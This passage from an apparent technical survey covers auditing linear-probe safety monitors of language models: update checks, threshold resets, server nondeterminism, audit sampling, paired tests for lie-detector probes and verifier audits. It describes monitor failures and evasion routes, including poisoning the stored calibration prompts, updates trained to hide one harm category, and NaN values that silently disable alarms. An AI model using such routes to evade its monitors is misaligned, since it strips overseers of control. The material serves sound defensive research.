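A developer can look for this damage with a stored set of trusted harmless prompts. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of their scores before the update, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same quantities afterwards, and $T$ the fixed threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, the false-positive rate changes by the factor

$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\!\left(\dfrac{T - \mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)}{1 - \Phi\!\left(\dfrac{T - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right)}$$

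The alarm sounds if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier example, the mean was 0, the standard deviation was 1 and the threshold was 2.33. If an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the estimated rate rises from 1.0 to 6.4 percent and $G$ is 6.4. If only the mean had changed, $G$ would have been 3.4.

To test how much the mean and standard deviation explain, Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old scores to match the new values of both. The adjusted scores predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 91 percent of 63 new cases. Among the 22 cases where the rate had moved noticeably, they did so in 77 percent.

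They then compared $G$ with two other alarms. The ranking check applies Duan's limits to AUROC, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a general test of whether two sets of scores have the same distribution. The table covers 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group and also includes a direct count of the stored prompts above the threshold.

| Alarm | Damaging updates caught | Harmless updates flagged |
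|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate, $G$ | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count of stored prompts | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Ranking check | 1.9% | 0% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reacts to changes anywhere in the scores, including changes too far below the threshold to matter. About two thirds of the cases in this comparison were damaging, which makes the test's false alarms look like less of a problem than they would be if damage were rarer. If only one update in ten were damaging, about half of the alarms from $G$ would be genuine, compared with a fifth of those from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

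The direct count is simpler than $G$ and about as good, but it depends on few prompts. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1 percent threshold, only about ten lie above the threshold. At the 0.1 percent rate that Anthropic used in its comparisons, a developer would need 10,000 prompts to get about ten. $G$ uses every prompt, but it relies more heavily on the bell curve at such extreme thresholds.

### Resetting the threshold safely

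Recomputing the threshold from the stored prompts' new scores brought the average false-positive rate to within 2 percent of its target in all nine results of the first group, but it doesn't restore lost detection. After the Mistral-7B update in the table's first row, the probe caught 35 percent of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40 percent before the update.

A developer who realigns a probe, as in Duan's repair, still has to reset its threshold. When Shire and Kim used a regression to map the new hidden states back to the old ones, AUROC stayed high, but the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every unit they tested. A map limited to rotations did better but still failed in 13 of 27 units.

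The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. If an attacker slips ten harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, and all ten score higher than the harmless ones, those ten fill the places above the threshold and push the threshold above every harmless prompt. In the experiments, the monitor then caught less than 2 percent of harmful prompts.

Setting the probe's threshold from live traffic instead of a stored set has a similar weakness, even without an attacker. When the share of harmful prompts in the traffic rose from 1 to 5 percent, one such method set the threshold so high that the probe caught only 21 to 32 percent of the harmful prompts.

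Harmless prompts also cannot reveal an update that hides one kind of harm. Shire and Kim trained updates to lower the probe's scores for a single category of harmful prompt. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering $G$ or the ranking check. A secret set of labelled harmful prompts from each category exposed all three updates, but no attacker tried to evade that test.

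### The same model on a different server

Even with unchanged weights, hidden states depend slightly on how a server runs the model. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total, and the order can depend on how many requests the server processes together. Khatri (2026, *Same Probe, Different Numbers*) measured the effect on 768 probes that detect spam or classify film reviews as positive or negative. The tests used three models, batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests, and one 32-bit and two 16-bit number formats.

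The table shows how often a probe's verdict changed between two setups. The last two columns separate cases by whether the two runs produced the same tokens at the points Khatri checked.

| Token the probe reads | All cases | Same tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th token of the reply | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
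| 20th | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding alone rarely changes a verdict on the same text. But it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size led to a different 20th token in a quarter of cases. A text classifier would also receive a different reply, so most of these changes are not specific to probes. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

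Most of the effect doesn't show up in average accuracy, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. At the 20th token, average accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points. Spam and film reviews are also fairly easy to classify, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive. Changing the graphics processor seems to matter little. When Shire and Kim ran Mistral-7B on two types of processor, the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3 percent.

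Gemma-3-4B produced values too large for the 16-bit format float16, and 80 percent of the stored results were "not a number" (NaN). This could disable a monitor without warning, because most programming languages treat the comparison "NaN is greater than the threshold" as false, so the monitor would not raise an alarm.

### Tests after an update

Together, these results support testing in the following order:

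1. Check that the hidden states are valid numbers and that the system text and chat format are the same as before. A change in format calls for the remaining tests even if the weights have not changed.
2. Score the trusted harmless prompts, compute $G$ and count the prompts above the threshold. This needs no new labels and comes before any test of ranking, because it catches far more of the damage.
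3. Score labelled harmful prompts from each category, including some kept secret. The detection rate shows whether the monitor has failed open, and AUROC shows whether a new threshold could be enough. A developer without labels can run the expensive check on a sample instead.
4. If the ranking has held, reset the threshold on the trusted prompts. If it has fallen, realign or retrain the probe first.
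5. Repeat the second and third tests on the repaired monitor, with the batch sizes and number format of the live service. If the probe reads replies, also count how many individual verdicts change between set-ups.

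## Auditing a probe with the check it replaced

A developer knows to retest a probe after updating the model, but nothing prompts a test when users or topics change and the model stays the same. In a cascade, the original check reviews every case the probe flags, so the developer learns about false alarms without extra effort. To find harmful cases that the probe cleared, the developer has to audit the probe by also running the check on some of the cleared cases.

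### How many cleared cases to check

Suppose that a share $p$ of cleared cases are misses, meaning that the check would have flagged them. If the developer checks $n$ cleared cases at random, the chance of seeing at least one miss is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.95 gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a miss that occurs once in 10,000 cleared cases, $n$ is 29,956, and it grows about tenfold if the miss occurs once in 100,000.

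The formula also works in reverse. If 30,000 random cases contain no miss, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. If they contain exactly one, the developer has only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400. Measuring the rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 misses, which means checking nearly a million cases if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

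The smaller audit is practical for a large service. If the service handles a million exchanges a day and its probe escalates 5.5 percent of them, as Anthropic's did, the check already runs 55,000 times a day. Checking another 1,000 random cleared cases a day would complete the audit in a month and add about 2 percent to the check's work. During that month, however, roughly 2,800 misses would get through, and about three of them would be in the audit's sample. A service with 1,000 exchanges a day would have to check nearly all of them for a month to complete the same audit.

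A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 cleared exchanges can also mean that the probe lets through almost half of the harmful ones. This happens if only 200 exchanges in a million are harmful and the probe clears about 95 of them.

The check's own false alarms can inflate the count of misses. If the check wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless cases, an audit of 30,000 cases will produce about 30 false alarms alongside the three real misses. Someone then has to read about 33 flagged cases to find the real misses. This is little work, but a developer who skips it will overestimate the miss rate by a factor of about 11.

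A probe's good results on ordinary traffic do not show how it will perform against someone trying to evade it. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) gives this warning about probes that monitor agents' use of tools.

### Checking suspicious cases more often

Many misses probably score just below the threshold, so it makes sense to check those cases more often. The developer then has to correct for the uneven sampling. If case $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of entering the audit, a miss found there stands for $1/\pi_i$ misses, and the estimated total is

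$$\hat M = \sum_{i \in \text{audit}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if the check flags the case and 0 if it does not. A miss that had a 2 percent chance of selection counts as 50. The estimate is right on average whatever probabilities the developer chooses, as long as none of them is zero.

The choice does affect how far off a single audit can be. The table is based on a million cleared cases, 100 of them misses, and a budget of 30,000 checks. The uneven audit checks the 10,000 highest-scoring cleared cases and 20,000 random ones from the rest.

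| Audit | Where the misses are | Misses seen, on average | Standard deviation of the estimated total | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anywhere | 3 | 57 | 5% |
| Uneven | 80 among the highest scores | 80 | 31 | 0% |
| Uneven | None among the highest scores | 2 | 70 | 13% |

The uneven audit finds 27 times as many of the probe's misses as random sampling does for the same money if the probe ranks most of them near the threshold, but random sampling is better if the probe ranks them low.

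A more aggressive rule makes this failure much worse. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) choose each case with a probability proportional to the predictor's uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, that uncertainty is $2\min(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is now the predicted probability. In tests on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, such methods needed fewer labels than ordinary sampling, in the best case over 80 percent fewer. None of these tests involved a safety monitor's misses.

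Suppose the average uncertainty among cleared cases is 0.01 and the budget covers 3 percent of them. A case with a score of 0.1 then has a 60 percent chance of selection, while a case with a score of 0.0001 has a chance of about 1 in 1,700. If all 100 misses have that low score, 94 percent of audits will find none of them and report a total of zero. The rest will find one or more and report at least 1,700. The average over all possible audits is still 100, but the developer runs only one. The formula for the variance shows the cause. If $f$ is the prediction, each case contributes in proportion to

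$$(Y-f)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right)$$

which is huge when the probe is confidently wrong and the chance of selection is tiny.

Confident misses are a realistic worry, since jokes and innocent openings misled McKenzie and colleagues' probe. The developer can limit the damage by using half the budget on cases chosen purely at random. Each cleared case then has at least a 1.5 percent chance of selection, and the audit will find at least one of those 100 low-scoring misses 78 percent of the time.

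### Prediction-powered inference

A developer may also want to track the share of all traffic that the check would flag, for example to notice a rise in misuse. The probe's scores provide a quick estimate because they cover all traffic, but the probe's errors bias it. Running the check on a small random sample gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Their method takes the probe's average over all $N$ cases and adds the average difference between check and probe on the $n$ audited ones:

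$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(Y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is the probe's verdict and $Y$ the check's. The 95 percent interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. Because $N$ is large, the width depends mostly on how much the two verdicts differ, not on how much the check's verdicts vary.

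Suppose the probe flags 3.1 percent of a million conversations. In a random audit of 2,000 from the same traffic, the probe and the check both flag 44, only the probe flags 16 and only the check flags 6. The check's flag rate minus the probe's is $(6-16)/2{,}000$, or −0.5 percentage points. Adding this to 3.1 percent gives a corrected estimate of 2.6 percent, give or take 0.46 points. The audit alone would give 2.5 percent, give or take 0.68 points, and would have to include about 4,400 cases to be as precise as the corrected estimate.

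The method doesn't assume that the probe is accurate, and a bad probe only makes the interval wider. But the audited cases have to come from the same traffic as the total, so last month's audit may give the wrong correction for this month's average. The probe must also not have been trained on the audited cases, since it would fit them unusually well and the correction would be too small. Labelled cases from deployment are also valuable training data, as McKenzie and colleagues found, so the developer can use them first to estimate the current probe's errors and then to train the next probe, which will need a fresh audit.

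Prediction-powered inference does not reduce the number of audits needed to find rare misses. The probe's verdict is always 0 among cleared cases, so the formula reduces to the plain average of the check's verdicts on the audited cases. Using the probe's score instead of its verdict helps only if misses score noticeably higher than other cleared cases. The interval above also relies on a bell-curve approximation that fails for very rare events. If the audit finds no misses among cleared cases, the formula gives an interval of zero width, while the earlier calculation correctly gives an upper limit of about $3/n$.

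### Warning signals without new labels

A developer can look for likely mistakes to audit without running the check first. If several probes trained for the same job give different verdicts on an input, at least one of them is wrong. The developer has to train these probes on different layers or different samples of the training data, because two penalised logistic regressions fitted to the same hidden states and labels end up with the same weights.

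The best figures on such disagreement come from image models. *Concept bottleneck models* first detect features such as leg colour, then use them to identify, for example, a bird's species. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares five interchangeable sets of feature detectors. For one photograph, their probabilities of grey legs were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Across the test set, disagreement about the species had a rank correlation of about −0.46 to −0.48 with being correct. This correlation is strong enough to help choose which cases to audit but too weak to replace the audit.

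*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement to test whether a deployed model as a whole has got worse. The method worked on images and health records and rarely flagged harmless changes in the data, but its detection rate varied noticeably from run to run.

*$D^2$-Monitor* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it token by token. It applies one linear probe at every step and records how close each score comes to the decision boundary. Probes did worse on texts whose scores hovered near the boundary, and this signal separated hard cases from easy ones better than the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities did. The signal takes almost no extra compute, since the probe has to compute the scores anyway.

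*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a hint changed a model's answer. Every predictor did worse, in one case by 0.275 AUROC, on questions where the hint's effect differed between the original wording and a paraphrase. Finding those questions takes extra runs of the model, so a developer could do it only for a sample of traffic.

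Another signal is the distance between a new hidden state and the ones the probe trained on. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average training state and $\Sigma$ describes how much the training states vary in each direction. If they have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 10 along another, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 5 in the first case and only 0.5 in the second. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes this distance from a set of trusted activations, in one version using only the directions with the most variation. It also tries the *local outlier factor*, which is high when a state has fewer close neighbours than those neighbours have themselves.

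Distance from the training data measures how unusual a case is, but a linear probe can handle many unusual cases correctly. The probe's score depends on only one direction, so a hidden state can be far from the training data in thousands of other directions without changing the score. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had the same weakness after model updates. The probe can also miss a case that is close to the training data.

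Distance is still worth tracking. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) plots the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers along the two directions that best predict correctness in the training data. The two groups were partly separate on familiar data and overlapped more on a data set left out of training. The separation mostly disappeared when the probe had trained on a different task. New probes trained on each data set still worked well, so the hidden states still contained the information, but in a different direction. If distance shows that much of the traffic is unfamiliar, the best response is therefore to label some of it and retrain the probe.

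A developer can also look for whole subjects on which the monitored model has become less reliable. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) estimates a model's accuracy on new subjects from the spread of its token probabilities. The simplest version, which worked best on questions with checkable answers, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled questions below it equals the model's error rate on them. The share of questions below that threshold on a new subject is the estimated error rate there. With two well-chosen sets of labelled questions, the method often worked on eight new subjects. It estimates how often the model is wrong rather than how often a probe misses an error, but a subject with many errors is a sensible place for extra checks.

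These signals are most useful in the uneven audit described earlier. When a probe confidently misses a case, it gives that case a low score, so sampling by score will rarely select it. But the case may still lie far from the training data, or a group of probes may disagree about it.

### Paired inputs with a known answer

A developer can avoid labelling by building pairs of inputs whose correct verdicts must differ. Kossen and colleagues tested uncertainty this way with the passage they added to trivia questions. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for safety probes by using GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of dangerous prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread.

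Their probes read the last token of the prompt and were trained on harmful prompts and ordinary instructions. They correctly classified 98.6 to 100 percent of the original harmful prompts, but only 8 to 37 percent of the harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites to remove the typical phrasing of harmful requests, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent, which shows that the probes had mostly learned how harmful requests are phrased.

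Scoring such a test by pairs is more informative than averaging accuracy. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5 percent accurate on the originals and 20.6 percent accurate on the rewrites, which averages to 60 percent, but it judged both members correctly in at most 20.6 percent of pairs. The ordinary instructions used for training probably contained few prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so a probe trained on harmless lookalikes should do better.

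von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built similar tests for linear probes that detect lies. They had models answer factual questions either as a normal assistant or as a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was staged. A person then reviewed the questions, labels and answers. In the easy version of the test, true answers follow the normal instructions and false ones follow the character's, so a probe can succeed by recognising the instructions. In the paired version, both answers follow the character's instructions.

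In a further test, the true answer breaks an instruction and the false answer follows it. The model has to put its answer to "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe trained on | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
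| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All four probes look usable in the first column. Two fail in the second, and a probe that passed both of those tests shows a weakness in the third. All but one of the older probes scored below 0.4 on the last test, and the exception ranked answers backwards on several other tests. The probe in the bottom row comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on the last test is unsurprising. Its lead in the second column is better evidence, because it was not trained on characters with false beliefs.

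A probe can pass a set of paired tests and still rely on a shortcut they don't cover. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's instructions. Each test covers only the shortcut its designers thought of, which is a reason to keep auditing random traffic.

### The audit of debate-trained verifiers

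Rephrasing can also expose failures that an average conceals. In September 2026, Wang, Shi and colleagues published an audit of the verifiers they had fine-tuned on debate transcripts. These are language models, not probes, but the method would suit either. It compares a verifier before and after training, on a main question that the debates covered and a related question that they did not. If $P$ is the probability the verifier gives to the right answer, the damage is

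$$\Delta = \frac{P_{\text{before}}^{\text{related}} - P_{\text{after}}^{\text{related}}}{\max\{\kappa,\; P_{\text{after}}^{\text{main}} - P_{\text{before}}^{\text{main}}\}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. If training raises the main probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the related one from 0.8 to 0.7, then $\Delta$ is 0.25. The audit counts a failure when $\Delta$ exceeds a limit, which the researchers chose by measuring verifiers they had deliberately trained to fail on related questions.

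In the first stage, a language model writes 100 paraphrases of the related question, and the auditor looks for any that causes a failure. On the questions about stories, verifiers trained on transcripts with a dishonest debater did better on average. Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer to related questions an average probability of 0.646 after this training, compared with 0.573 after training on honest debates. But the search also found failures on more questions after training on dishonest debates. For gpt-oss-20b, it found them on 103 of 222 related questions, compared with 90 after honest debates. Chance could explain a gap of that size in one comparison, but the gap was in the same direction for all three models.

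The definition of failure may account for part of the gap. Because $\Delta$ divides by the improvement on the main question, a verifier that improved less gets a higher score for the same loss. Llama's average probability on the main questions rose by 0.30 after dishonest debates and by 0.36 after honest ones. That difference alone would make $\Delta$ about a fifth higher after dishonest debates. A single bad paraphrase in 100 also counts as a failure. If a verifier failed on 1 percent of independent paraphrases, the search would find a failure 63 percent of the time.

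The second stage applies only when the search finds nothing. The auditor draws fresh, independent paraphrases and tests them one at a time. After $t$ successes in a row, the verifier's reliability on paraphrases of this type is at least

$$L_t = \eta^{1/t}$$

with confidence $1-\eta$. For 95 percent confidence, $\eta$ is 0.05.

| Trials without a failure | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
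|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 29,956 | 99.99% |

The last row matches the earlier audit of 30,000 cleared cases because both calculations give the number of consecutive successes needed. Wang, Shi and colleagues stopped at 100 paraphrases per generator, so their audit could support a success rate of at most 97 percent.

An auditor may look at the bound after every trial and stop at any time. With many statistical tests, stopping when the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high. Here a single failure sets the bound to zero, so stopping early only gives a weaker bound.

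The guarantee covers only paraphrases from the generator used in the audit. The researchers used two generators, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, and reported the lower of the two bounds. If real users phrase questions differently, the auditor has to subtract $r$ from the bound, where $r$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the generator and real users give to any set of phrasings. With $r = 0.1$, a bound of 0.97 falls to 0.87. The audit cannot measure $r$, so the bound is only suggestive for phrasings from anyone else.

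An auditor could test a distilled probe by paraphrasing a case that the check flags and counting a success each time the probe also flags the new version. If the paraphrases preserve the meaning, the check has to run only once per case.

### Errors that the check and the probe share

An audit with the original check measures how often the probe disagrees with it. Suppose the probe clears 100 harmful cases, and the check normally catches 90 percent of harmful cases. If their errors were independent, a full audit would find about 90 of the 100. But the probe was trained on the check's verdicts, so the harmful cases it clears are disproportionately ones the check also clears. The check might catch only 20 of them, and the developer would conclude that the probe had missed 20 cases instead of all 100. If the probe copied the check perfectly, the audit would find no misses, however many harmful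 cases both cleared. A probe that copies the check more closely therefore gets better audit results even if it is no more accurate.

Errors in stored labels have the same effect. In their study of reasoning failures, Subhnil and colleagues trained and scored probes on a set of labels, then found that some of the labels marked correct answers as wrong. Correcting them raised the AUROC by at most 0.004, so the mistakes did little harm in this case. The researchers could tell only because they had a corrected set to compare with.

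Paired inputs provide evidence that doesn't depend on the check, because they are built so that the right answer is known. Running the check and the probe on the same pairs also helps locate a fault. If the check changes its verdict when it should and the probe doesn't, the probe failed to learn that distinction in training, and better pooling or more data may fix this. If neither changes its verdict when it should, the check is at least partly at fault.

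Human reviewers can find errors outside the pairs if they also read cases that both monitors cleared. To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these cases are shared misses, they would have to read about 3,000 chosen at random without finding a miss. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours.

A second check that works differently can cover more cases. A web search, for example, may expose a popular falsehood that semantic entropy passes. Two such checks also allow an estimate of what both have missed, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose that one check finds 12 real misses in an audit sample, the other finds 10, and 4 are the same. The second check found a third of the first one's misses, so its own 10 are probably about a third of the total:

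$$\frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30$$

Together, the two checks found 18 different misses, and we estimate that there are about 12 more that neither found. The estimate assumes that the checks' errors are independent. If both tend to overlook the same cases, their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Two judges built on the same language model would therefore be a poor choice.

When independent evidence reveals an error that the probe shares with the check, retraining the probe on more of the check's verdicts will only reproduce the error. The developer has to repair the check, or replace its labels on the affected cases, before training a new probe.
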